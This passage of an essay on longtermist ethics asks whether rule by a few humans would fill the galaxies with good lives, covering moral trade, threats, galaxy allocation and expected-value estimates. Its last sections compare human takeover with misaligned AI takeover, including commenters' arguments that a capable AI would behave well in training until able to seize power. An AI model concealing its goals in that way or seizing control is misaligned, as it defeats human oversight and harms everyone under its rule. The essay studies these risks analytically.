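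The last difficulty seems less serious here than in Forethought's essay, which is about whether people would find the very best use of the galaxies. That use could be something no human has thought of. The idea that it would be good for many happy people to exist is easy to explain, and most people in Caviola's surveys mildly agreed with something like it. A ruler who rejected it would probably understand it but not care.

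### Where reflection might lead

Even rulers who sincerely wanted to do what is best could reach different conclusions. Forethought's main argument for expecting this covers two possibilities about the nature of morality.

If moral realism is true, there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Advisers might discover them, but a ruler could find them strange and unappealing. Some philosophers hold that sincerely believing an act is right always gives a person some motivation to do it. If so, a ruler who expected the facts to move them to act against their own interests could avoid learning them, much as people avoid lectures about giving to charity. Other philosophers think a person can believe an act is right and have no motivation to do it, in which case a ruler could accept everything the advisers said without acting on it.

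If moral realism is false, then on one common view, what is good from a person's point of view is whatever they would endorse after reflecting in the way they prefer. Two people may differ in their starting intuitions, how much weight they give those intuitions, which arguments they count as persuasive, and how far they are willing to move from their present values. Forethought compares them to two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions. After ten metres they are still close together, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. People today agree about a good deal, but perhaps only because they have done so little of this reflection.

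Forethought adds that two rulers could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about what pleasure is, which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Greenblatt similarly guesses that if two agents both set out to create good experiences, each might easily consider the other's use of computing power a hundred times less valuable than their own.

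A disagreement of that size matters a great deal to whether the future will be close to the best possible, but much less to whether a full universe would be better than a small court. Suppose a ruler creates 10⁵⁸ lives, each only a hundredth as good, by our standards, as the lives we would have chosen. Together they would still be worth as much as 10⁵⁶ of the better lives, far more than the 10¹³ lives of a small court.

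The more worrying disagreements are about whether to create people at all. A ruler who reflected carefully might decide that Narveson was right about neutrality, or that preventing misery matters more than anything else. They would then keep the population small on principle, and their advisers might be unable to show that this was a mistake. Moorhouse describes another disagreement, between people who think a great future must remain recognisably human and those who think it must be radically different, perhaps with AI successors in charge. Thoughtful people hold both views, which could lead to very different decisions about digital minds.

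### Reasons to expect agreement

Greenblatt is more hopeful. He expects "substantial convergence among morally thoughtful humans" towards views like his own, which he calls utilitarian-ish, because people who bother to reflect on their preferences may end up in a similar position to his. He expects less agreement between himself and AI systems. He summarizes this view rather than arguing for it in full. He also cares less about any of his preferences that turn out to be accidental, meaning that other thoughtful people don't share them. If many people felt this way, some of their disagreements would matter less to them as they reflected.

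This is a reasonable expectation about thoughtful people, but a ruler may not be one of them. Greenblatt says that selfishness and thoughtlessness could affect humans and AI systems equally, and that the important comparison is between the altruistic and thoughtful members of each group. That comparison makes sense when many people share power. If one person has all of it, what thoughtful people would have agreed on matters only if that person is one of them.

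Past moral progress may give little support to the hopeful view. Over the last few centuries, many societies have turned against slavery and accepted democracy and equal rights for women, but these changes may have come from pressures that nobody could put on a ruler who controlled every army and factory. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, whose president announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

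People who don't exist also can't protest or strike the way oppressed groups have. If moral progress mostly happens when the victims demand it, we shouldn't expect it to lead rulers to fill empty galaxies with people.

Forethought takes more seriously one possible route to agreement, in which a wonderful experience shows whoever has it that such experiences are good. A ruler who tried the best experiences technology could provide might then want others to have them. This would make agreement more likely among all minds capable of such experiences, including aliens and AI systems, so it is not a reason to prefer human rulers. Forethought thinks such views have some merit but that nobody should be confident in them.

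In the comments on *AI 2040 Plan A*, several people discussed coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. A common objection is that someone who has thought for a thousand years may have become a stranger to their present self. To address this, one commenter suggested simulating many possible later selves, asking them to help the present self according to its current values, and acting only where they agree. A ruler might be more willing to accept such advice. But if the ruler currently wants a small court, these advisers might only help to build a better one.

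### How moral trade works

The galaxies could end up full of people even if rulers disagree about what is good. In a moral trade, parties with different values make an exchange that gives each of them more of what they think is good. Suppose Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. If Bob starts recycling in return for Annie no longer littering, both think the world has improved.

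Forethought illustrates this with a case in which most people would be satisfied with a happy, prosperous society in the Milky Way, while a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could keep the Milky Way and let the minority have every other galaxy. The majority would then have nearly everything they wanted, and the minority would lose only about one galaxy in 20 billion. Forethought thinks this kind of combination of partial agreement and trade is the most likely route to a future close to the best possible.

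To gain so much, a small minority would need to own something that the others wanted more than distant galaxies. For example, ten rulers might each own 2 billion galaxies and a tenth of the Milky Way, or about 10 billion of its stars. One is an altruist who doesn't care where happy people live, and the other nine only want stars close to home. The altruist could trade their share of the Milky Way for the others' distant galaxies. Each of the nine would then have 11% more nearby stars, and the altruist would have ten times as many galaxies.

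People can also gain from trade because they differ about timing or risk. Some may want their share soon while others are happy to wait, and some may accept the risk that aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. An altruist who was patient and indifferent to location would have a lot to trade.

Greenblatt's version has a larger minority. Suppose people who reflect on their values and want to do good on the largest possible scale control 10% of resources, and people competing for status control the other 90%. If the status seekers mostly compete for land on Earth or the most attractive stars, the altruists can buy computing power from them quite cheaply and end up with most of it. Greenblatt doesn't claim the true figure is 10%, but the example shows that altruists could end up with a much larger share than they started with if the others wanted something else.

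Some trades would improve lives without transferring any galaxies. Suppose most rulers were indifferent to the welfare of their digital servants, and making the servants happier would use few resources. A minority who did care could offer the other rulers something in return for doing it. Parties might also agree on something that serves both their values. Forethought's example is a society of minds that are both blissful and wise, which would please people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom. A ruler who wanted worshippers and a ruler who wanted happy people might likewise agree to create happy worshippers.

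### When trade fails

Rulers have little to trade when they all have linear wants for the same resources. If one wants as many temples as possible and another wants as many happy people as possible, each will value the last galaxy as much as the first, and neither can offer the other anything better than a galaxy. This can happen even when their values are similar. Two people who want to fill the universe with worship of different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with an environmentalist.

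The timing of a deal can matter too. Some people have basic wants that are easy to satisfy, and beyond those they value each extra resource as much as the last. They might want a long and comfortable life above all, and then as many monuments as possible. While they are still insecure, they might give up most of the galaxies in return for a promise of comfort. Once they were very rich, they would already have the comfort and would bargain hard for each galaxy, so an altruist would do better to make the deal early.

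Superintelligent AI could help by finding deals that people would miss and drafting contracts that nobody could break, but distance would make some of those contracts hard to enforce. In an example from Forethought's proposal for surveillance on every probe, Earl, on Earth, agrees to use some of his resources to produce as much happiness as possible, and Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run copies of Earl. From a distance, a computer running copies of Earl might look just like one running anything else. Even if Earl could tell the difference, he might keep his side of the bargain for 2 million years before learning whether Andy had complied.

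A simple exchange of territory would be easier to enforce, since each side would only have to stay out of the other's galaxies. But rulers would still need to recognise one another's property. If they decided everything by majority vote instead, the majority could ban projects that mattered only to the minority. Nine rulers who found digital minds distasteful could forbid them everywhere, so a tenth who wanted to create them could not trade for a place to do so.

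### Why the number of rulers matters

Trade can help only if at least one person in the ruling group wants many people to flourish. Suppose each ruler has a probability p of being a scope-sensitive altruist, meaning someone whose concern for others grows in proportion to the number of lives affected. If the rulers' values are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of n rulers is such an altruist is

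1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that each ruler is a scope-sensitive altruist | One ruler | Ten rulers | A hundred rulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.99% |

If all the other rulers have satiable wants, a single altruist could trade for almost everything. In that case, the table gives roughly the expected share of the galaxies that would go to altruistic uses. If each person has a 1% chance of being an altruist, replacing one ruler with a hundred would raise that share from 1% to 63%.

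If the other rulers have linear wants, altruists can use only what they already own. On average, 1% of rulers are altruists, so altruists' expected share of the galaxies is 1% however many rulers there are. The number of rulers would still affect the range of likely outcomes. With a hundred rulers, each would own about 200 million galaxies, enough for some 10⁵⁶ lives on Bostrom's figures, and there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them was an altruist. With a single ruler, there would be a 99% chance that altruists owned nothing.

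The answer probably lies between these two cases. A ruling group might include eight people who would sell distant galaxies for almost anything and one who wants to cover them with monuments. An altruist could then buy galaxies from the eight, but would have to bid against the monument builder for them.

The calculation also assumes that the rulers' values are independent, which they would rarely be. Leaders choose allies who agree with them, and a family, a junta or a company's board may share an ideology. To allow for this, suppose there is an 80% chance that everyone in the group simply shares the founder's values, and a 20% chance that their values are independent. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one altruist among ten rulers falls from 9.6% to

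0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 9.6% = 2.7%.

Among a hundred rulers, it falls from 63% to 13%. A hundred people who think alike are not much better than one.

Selection could lower p as well. If people who seize power are a tenth as likely as others to be scope-sensitive altruists, the first row of the table applies instead of the second. But p might be higher than in the general population if rulers came from those with substantial influence over AI. Greenblatt thinks that people interested in reflection and altruism on a large scale already hold a significant share of wealth, and that they are even better represented among those with such influence.

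An altruist would also have to stay in the group. If the other nine rulers wanted more for themselves, they might push the altruist out rather than trade, especially if the altruist was reluctant to use force.

Forethought lists concentrated power among the main obstacles to moral trade, because a small group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. It relies on trade working even if only one person in a million has those values. At that rate, a world of 8 billion property owners would include about 8,000 such people, while a group of a hundred rulers would have a 0.01% chance of including even one.

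### Threats

Bargaining also lets people profit from threats. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat. If he gives in, she uses his resources for things he doesn't value. Either way, the outcome is probably worse by Bob's values than if Alice didn't exist.

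A ruler who cares about strangers would be an obvious target for extortion, because other rulers could threaten to create people and make them suffer. The more the altruist cared, the more they might give up to prevent it. Forethought suspects that people with the right moral views may also be less willing to make threats themselves. They could therefore lose most of their resources, including any galaxies they had bought, to whichever ruler was most willing to be cruel, even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

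Carrying out a threat could be far worse. If the same resources can produce misery a thousand times as intense as happiness, using 0.1% of the galaxies to torture people would cancel the happiness in the rest. But 0.1% is still 20 million galaxies, so a ruler would need to be extraordinarily vindictive or have made a commitment they could not escape. On views that give special weight to suffering, carrying out a much smaller threat could make the future worse than an empty universe.

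Threats are one way in which several rulers could be worse than one, since a sole ruler has nobody to threaten. It is hard to say how likely this is. Forethought says it hasn't studied threats in depth and that little public research exists, partly because researchers worry that discussing threats could make them more common. It also doubts that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

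The AI enforcers that Forethought proposes to put on every probe might help by stopping anyone from creating astronomical amounts of suffering, which would remove the means of making the worst threats. People could also ask them to enforce contracts between galaxies. But if all the enforcers were copies of one system, a single flaw could affect every settlement. A bad set of rules could also last forever. Forethought says it would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the enforcers would stick to a narrow set of rules. A few rulers who controlled the rules could use the enforcers to keep everyone else out of the galaxies.

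### Dividing the galaxies among everyone

If more owners are better, the obvious step is to give everyone a share, and several people proposed ways to do this in 2026. The most detailed plan comes from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the team moved its ideas about allocating galaxies out of the main text because they might put off policymakers in Washington.

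A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum summarises the plan as giving everyone an equal share that they could sell. Very roughly, each person would receive a star in the Milky Way, a galaxy, and an Earth-sized part of the solar collectors around the Sun. The commenter suggests letting people sell these separately. People who wanted to help present-day relatives could then make a moral trade by selling their galaxies to people who cared about the distant future.

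One critic in the comments on *AI 2040 Plan A* doubts that many people would sell their galaxies. There might not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of owners, even if most cared only slightly about keeping their galaxies. Some might keep theirs in the hope of being worshipped by new forms of life there.

But a large population wouldn't depend on these sales, because scope-sensitive altruists would already have galaxies of their own to fill. The sales would affect whether everyone else's galaxies were filled too.

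The critic also worries about giving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. A defender replies that the plan would ban slavery and torture, and might guarantee people the right to leave. The defender thinks the obvious alternative is an all-out war of ideas, and points out that religious tolerance has worked better than fighting over religion. The defender also doubts that settlers would keep the same dogmas for thousands of years. Another participant is less sure, because believers could tell their AI systems to keep them faithful, and others might copy them to prove their own devotion. The defender accepts that some would do this but expects them to control only a small part of the universe.

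*Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects to letting people sell their shares at all, because the rich would buy up other people's galaxies and wealth at the time advanced AI arrived would determine who owned the universe forever. Someone with a thousand galaxies would have about a thousand times as much usable energy as someone with one, and might live a thousand times as long. When post-Soviet Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies, many sold them cheaply and a few people soon controlled the companies. The essay proposes a ban on selling, pledging or leasing the shares, like existing bans on selling organs or assigning many pension rights.

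Such a ban would protect people from poor bargains, but it would also prevent moral trade. According to the essay, nearly everyone would probably find some use for their share, even if they only mined it and sent the output back to Earth. But about nine tenths of the galaxies are too far away to send anything back. If their owners couldn't sell them to someone with plans for them, many would probably stay empty. Allowing sales makes a universe full of minds more likely if the keenest buyers are altruists, but it makes a universe of monuments more likely if they are vain.

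The essay's other idea is to allocate only the nearest 1,000 light years now and leave each further shell of the same thickness to a later competition or civic process. There would be about 16.5 million shells, and the first would contain about 2 parts in 10²² of the reachable volume, so nearly all of it would remain unallocated. A commenter objected that people could clone themselves to claim more in later rounds. The author replied that a person's clones could all count as one claimant, but that rule might be hard to apply to copies that had lived apart for a million years.

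*In Defense of ASI Socialism* (Guthmann 2026) goes further and proposes abolishing private control of capital just before superintelligence arrives. A superintelligent system would then run the economy under a constitution that required equal distribution. Guthmann would rather stop AI development before that point, but prefers this arrangement to letting people own galaxies because they were already rich when superintelligence arrived. Guthmann argues that even an economy only 1% as productive as capitalism could give everyone a very good standard of living. One reader replied that the proposal sounded less like socialism than enlightened despotism by a ruler nobody could challenge.

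Guthmann's plan could also produce a small-court future, with everyone now alive as the court. A system that aims to give existing people good and fairly equal lives might need only a few stars, and it would have no instruction to create anyone else.

In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib oppose both common ownership and equal division of resources. When everyone owns a resource, nobody has much reason to develop it. When millions of people each own a tiny piece, anyone who wants to use the resource must bargain with all of them, and a few can hold out for more. They think clear, medium-sized property rights usually work best, even if whoever arrives first gets to keep what they find. Trade would then move resources to the people who valued them most. They note that Rockefeller and Carnegie once dominated oil and steel, but neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets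 today.

This argument works much better in a democracy than under a few rulers. As Goldstein and Salib say, the US government broke up Standard Oil, and nobody could do that to people who controlled the government and the army. They also argue that an owner who hoards a resource risks losing out when others invent substitutes, but a ruler who leaves galaxies idle may not care about losing money. And in a market, valuing a galaxy most means being willing to pay the most for it, and the highest bidder could be a temple builder who already has a million galaxies.

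Any division might also come too early. *Carving up the future* notes that Spain and Portugal agreed to split the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return, before anyone had mapped the continent and before people even agreed that he had found one. A hasty treaty about space could allocate shares just as carelessly. If governments received shares in proportion to population, for example, a dictator with a billion subjects could end up with 2.5 billion galaxies.

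*On Owning Galaxies* rejects the premise that today's property rights would survive superintelligence, and attributes the belief to a lack of imagination. That objection is strongest against plans that rely only on legal claims. A deed to a galaxy is worth something only if whoever controls the probes respects it, and a few people who had already taken over the world would not need to respect it. A plan could protect anyone's share from them only if it was in force before they gained control and had enforcers they could not command.

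## How much value a human-ruled future would hold

We can calculate the expected value of rule by a few by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The example below uses the total view, on a scale where an empty universe is worth 0% and the best attainable future is worth 100%. The probabilities are invented for illustration, because nobody knows the real ones.

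| Outcome | Invented probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small court with idle galaxies | 88% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| Rulers deliberately create good lives on half of all resources | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Mass suffering, half as bad as the best future is good | 2% | −50% | −1% |
| Expected value | | | 4% |

On these figures, rule by a few is worth, on average, 4% of the best attainable future. By far the most likely result is a nearly worthless universe, and the whole 4% comes from a one-in-ten chance of something much better.

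A small court around human rulers would hold a tiny fraction of the value the future could have, even if its members lived extremely well. On Bostrom's figures, a court of a million people that lasted a billion years would be worth about 10⁻⁴⁵ times as much as the best future. If its members were a million times happier than anyone else could be, that would rise to about 10⁻³⁹.

### Which numbers matter

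The next table changes one number at a time. Where a probability rises or falls, the court's probability makes up the difference.

| Change | Expected value |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| The courtiers are a million times happier | 4% |
| The chance of deliberate creation is 20% | 9% |
| The chance of deliberate creation is 1% | −0.5% |
| Rulers who create good lives use all resources | 9% |
| Rulers who create good lives use a tenth of resources | 0% |
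| The chance of mass suffering is 0.2% | 4.9% |
| The chance of mass suffering is 10% | 0% |
| The suffering is ten times as bad | −5% |

The chance that rulers deliberately create flourishing minds and the share of resources they devote to it matter equally, because the calculation multiplies them. *The case for trying to make good futures better* makes the same point about the future in general. If people would otherwise achieve a near-best future, using only half of space well loses as much expected value as a 50% chance of extinction.

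How well the rulers use those resources matters too. If the lives they create contain only a hundredth of the welfare that the same resources could have produced, the 5% in the first table shrinks to 0.05%, and the expected value of the whole future falls to about −1%. The result is much the same if the rulers fill half the galaxies with biological humans and forbid digital minds, provided digital minds can have welfare.

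The severity of the suffering is the most open-ended number, because the scale caps the best future at 100% but sets no limit on how bad a future can be. If designers can make misery a hundred times as intense as the best happiness, a 2% chance that half of all resources go to producing it brings the expected value to −95%. Anyone who thinks this is possible should care more about keeping cruel people out of power than about finding generous ones.

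### The same probabilities on two other views

On a view that puts a low ceiling on value, the size of the court can matter more than anything else. Take the earlier formula g/(1 + g), with flourishing measured in common-sense utopias of a hundred billion people, and suppose that misery has a matching floor. Good lives on half of all resources are then worth almost 100% and mass suffering almost −100%. A court of a million people is worth about 0.001%, so the expected value is

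0.88 × 0.00001 + 0.10 × 1 − 0.02 × 1 ≈ 8%.

If the rulers instead kept a hundred billion happy people around them, their solar system would be worth 50%, and the expected value would rise to 52%. Doubling the chance of deliberate creation would then raise it only to 57%. These figures assume a limit on how much misery can count against a future. If there is no such limit but the value of good is still capped, a 2% chance of misery around half of 10²² stars outweighs everything else by a factor of about 10²⁰.

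A simple person-affecting view counts only people who exist in any case, here the 8 billion now alive. Let 100% mean that all of them have the best lives attainable. Suppose that they get such lives if the rulers are generous enough to create new people, and get nothing of value if the rulers cause mass suffering. If v is how well they do under a small court, the expected value is

0.88v + 0.10.

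This comes to 89% if the court's rulers give everyone else nine tenths of the best attainable life, and to 10% if they let everyone else die. Neither distant galaxies nor the rulers' plans for new minds affect the answer. Greenblatt thinks a trillionth of all resources would easily be enough to let every living person live as long as they liked and to keep human civilisation going. A trillionth of 10²² stars is about 10 billion, or slightly more than one per person.

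Greenblatt finds pure person-affecting views very implausible, because they imply that torturing any number of new people doesn't matter. If the misery of new people matters but their happiness doesn't, he thinks the chance to reduce suffering in the far future probably outweighs everything else. He also points out that concern for existing people needn't level off. Someone who wanted as much happiness as possible for existing people could fill the galaxies with happy copies of them. Hardly anyone wants this, and Greenblatt concludes that people who call their views person-affecting mostly mean that they care about existing people and their concern levels off.

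### Published estimates

In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill estimated that if humanity survives, the future will have less than 1% of the value it could have. According to Forethought, some arguments about moral agreement and trade later raised his estimate closer to 10%, and further analysis lowered it to between 5% and 10%.

Forethought's *Supplement* sets out the model behind this estimate. It approximates the expected value of the future as

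S × F,

where S, for Surviving, is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. MacAskill's 5% to 10% is an estimate of F. If S were 80% and F were 7.5%, the future as a whole would be worth 6% of the best feasible one.

The 4% in the invented example measures something different from MacAskill's similar figure. His estimate averages over every way humanity might survive, including democratic futures with billions of owners and plenty of moral trade. A permanent small court might not count as survival in this model because, on the total view, rulers who closed off the galaxies forever would cause a near-total loss of value. If they did so this century, the loss would lower S rather than F.

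Other figures that people quote come from the comments on *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post in which Barnett asked for the best article arguing that AI could well cause a catastrophe. Greenblatt wrote that he would be reasonably happy to hand the universe to aliens, and thought this would preserve 50% to 90% of the value of human control. For AI systems that had taken over, he gave 10% to 30% as an example.

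These percentages are measured against the value humans would achieve, which may be a small fraction of the value of the best attainable future. The table converts them to percentages of the best future's value, under two assumptions about how much humans would achieve.

| Who controls the universe | Relative to human control | If human control is worth 4% of the best | If human control is worth 10% of the best |
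|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 100% | 4% | 10% |
| Aliens | 50–90% | 2–3.6% | 5–9% |
| AI systems that took over | 10–30% | 0.4–1.2% | 1–3% |

Someone could accept Greenblatt's ratios and still think human control would lose nearly all the possible value. His ratios are also about human control in general, and he might give a lower figure for a single dictator.

Another participant replied that it was strange to rank aliens so far above AI systems, which at least learn from human writing. Relative to aligned AI built tomorrow, that participant gave unaligned AI built tomorrow 15% of the value and aligned AI built in a hundred years only 50%. The 50% figure would make little sense on the total view, since a century's delay loses almost none of the galaxies. The participant explained that they cared a lot about people who exist now and their communities, much of which would be gone by then.

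Some estimates are high because of what they assume. *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* disputes Nate Soares's claim that utopia has a 100% chance if people have already solved every problem involved in aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want. That estimate doesn't cover a ruler whose AI merely follows orders. According to the essay, obedient AI would not solve problems such as making moral progress, avoiding catastrophic conflict and protecting the welfare of digital minds.

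All these numbers are judgements. MacAskill's estimate rose about tenfold when he encountered some new arguments, and Greenblatt says he has little confidence about many of the moral questions. The numbers are useful mainly for showing what their authors believe and what changed their minds.

### Who seizes power

The invented 10% chance of deliberate creation might be reasonable for a person picked at random, but people who take over the world are not a random sample. Davidson (2025) argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that people vary enormously in how moral they are, and that those willing to seize power are more likely to have the "dark triad" traits: narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate others). Davidson also thinks humans are more likely than AI systems to do terrible things out of sadism or revenge.

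A second invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that one person in ten has strong dark traits, and that these people are each twenty times as likely as anyone else to seize power. Their share among rulers is then

(0.1 × 20) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) = 69%.

Suppose also that someone with dark traits has a 1% chance of using half of all resources to create good lives and an 11% chance of causing mass suffering. For everyone else, the chances are 11% and 1%, respectively. A random person would then have a 10% chance of creating the good lives and a 2% chance of causing mass suffering, as in the original example.

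| Ruler | Chance of creating good lives | Chance of mass suffering | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random person | 10% | 2% | 4% |
| A person who seized power | 4.1% | 7.9% | −1.9% |
| The same, if security makes dark rulers less cruel | 4.1% | 2.4% | 0.9% |

Selection makes this future worse than an empty universe. But Davidson argues that people with dark traits often mistreat others because it helps them get something, and that a world leader with amazing technology and unlimited wealth would have less to gain from it. The last row shows the result if this lowers their chance of causing mass suffering from 11% to 3%.

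But security does nothing to raise the 4.1%. Having no reason to hurt anyone doesn't give a ruler a reason to create anyone new, and the ruler may simply enjoy a life of luxury. Security also doesn't remove sadism or the desire for revenge, since a sadist hurts people for its own sake.

Davidson calls his essay a rough research note and gives no data on the personalities of people who seized power, so the strength of the selection is a guess. The selection may also work partly in the other direction. He argues that whether someone seizes power depends mainly on their respect for law, property and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on their long-term goals. But people with a plan for the galaxies have to take over the world to carry it out, which gives them more reason to try than people who only want comfort. Ruthless people with grand plans may be overrepresented among rulers, including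 some who want to create vast numbers of happy people. Others would want to spread a faith or punish its enemies, so this would raise the chances of both the best and the worst futures.

### Whether rulers would need other people

One commenter in the LessWrong debate over Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued that even bad rulers would want other people to exist. The commenter reasoned that once people's physical needs are met, most of what they want involves other people, whether that is unconditional love or having everyone cower in fear. Rulers couldn't have either in an empty world, and the commenter guessed that AI imitations wouldn't satisfy them.

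An opponent replied that past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, so their behaviour is weak evidence about a ruler who could replace anyone on Earth with something more agreeable. An uncaring dictator might prefer AI companions, which could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than humans. The opponent thought Hitler might well have killed over 95% of humanity if his power had been unlimited.

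This dispute matters a great deal for people alive today, but much less on the total view. A ruler who needs to be loved or feared needs an audience, but even a few million people would be a small population compared with the number of minds the future could hold.

Another commenter was more optimistic about distant galaxies, because power-seeking people can have terrible goals for what happens around them but rarely have strong preferences about places they will never see. The commenter thought that if a human dictator's rule went wrong, the universe would likely still be mostly pretty good, but worse in regions that can easily communicate with the dictator and bad wherever the dictator is watching.

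This would greatly improve the odds if it were right, but it requires someone other than the dictator to settle those galaxies. Suppose that a tenth of small-court rulers let anyone leave who wanted to, and that the emigrants created good lives on half of all resources. That would add

0.88 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 4.4%

to the original 4%, and so more than double the value of rule by a few. A ruler could achieve this out of sheer indifference.

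A commenter objected that an ideal power-seeker would never let people live freely elsewhere, and would instead send probes to convert all reachable matter into stored energy and put off their own death for as long as physics allows. The commenter also thought most people have political beliefs about how others ought to live, some of them quite ugly. For a ruler who stayed on Earth, hoarding energy would make sense only in the nearest tenth of the galaxies. Ugly political beliefs are a more serious problem, because a ruler can hold them about people everywhere.

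### Human rule and AI rule

Many people assume that rule by humans, however few or selfish, would be better than rule by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. One reason is that humans share tastes for love, play and beauty. Davidson agrees that most people like happiness, games and friendship, and that we know far less about what future AI systems will want.

Because of those shared tastes, a human ruler's court would probably be a good place to live, at least for the ruler's friends. But they don't guarantee a large population, because a ruler can satisfy a taste for friendship with a few hundred friends and a taste for beauty with one well-kept planet. On the total view, a happy court and a universe full of paperclips are both worth almost nothing, so the comparison between human and AI rulers depends on the small chances that either would create vast numbers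 of good lives or vast suffering.

Davidson leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, while developers try to reward only good behaviour in AI systems and can monitor them closely during training. He described the models of early 2025 as more patient, honest and selfless than people. An AI system that seized power would clearly have failed to learn obedience, but he sees this as only moderate evidence that it had also failed to learn good values. It might waste large parts of the future and still create much that humans would value. He also expects AI rulers to make fewer disastrous mistakes, for example in handling threats, though a human who followed AI advice could do as well.

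Davidson admits that later AI systems may turn out worse. If developers train them mostly on automated tasks such as programming and research, they may acquire drives to finish tasks and use resources efficiently, and might then fill the universe with activity that has almost no value for anyone. Several commenters went further, arguing that a sufficiently capable system would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour would earn reward until it could take over. Training therefore couldn't distinguish systems with kind goals from those waiting to take over. One commenter concluded that Davidson is right if alignment is easy but not if it is hard.

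The best reply in favor of human rule is that humans are more likely to fill the universe with happy lives on purpose. Some people already want to do this, so we know that human minds can have that goal. Human rulers know from their own experience what happiness is like, and they could still adopt the goal after a million years. One LessWrong commenter added that as long as humans survive, even a terrible regime might give way to a better one, whereas extinction is permanent. Another pointed out that rulers with advanced AI might be immortal and safe from assassins, which would make such a change much less likely.

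A few more invented numbers show how close the comparison could be. If an AI system that seized power had a 3% chance of creating good lives on half of all resources and a 0.2% chance of causing mass suffering, its rule would be worth 1.4% of the best attainable future. Rule by a random human would be worth more, at 4%, but rule by a human who had seized power would be worth less, at 0.9% or −1.9% depending on how much security reduced their cruelty. In the −1.9% case, even an AI system that cared only about paperclips would be preferable, because its rule would be worth 0.

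The claim that human rule is better than rule by a misaligned AI can be defended if seizing power selects only mildly for cruelty and the ruler is open to persuasion. On the total view, it is too strong to claim that any human ruler is better than any misaligned AI. Greenblatt's ratios favour human control by a factor of three to ten, but an advantage that size could disappear if seizing power selected strongly against kindness.

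The comparison between human rule and AI takeover looks very different to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. To them, it matters how good life is at the ruler's court and whether anyone outside it survives. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argues that, on typical worldviews, whether we expect misaligned AI to kill 25% of people or 90% shouldn't change our actions much, partly because the future would be much less good either way. But on a simple person-affecting view, the difference between those estimates is about 5 billion lives, and a human ruler who kept everyone alive would be far better than an AI system that did not.
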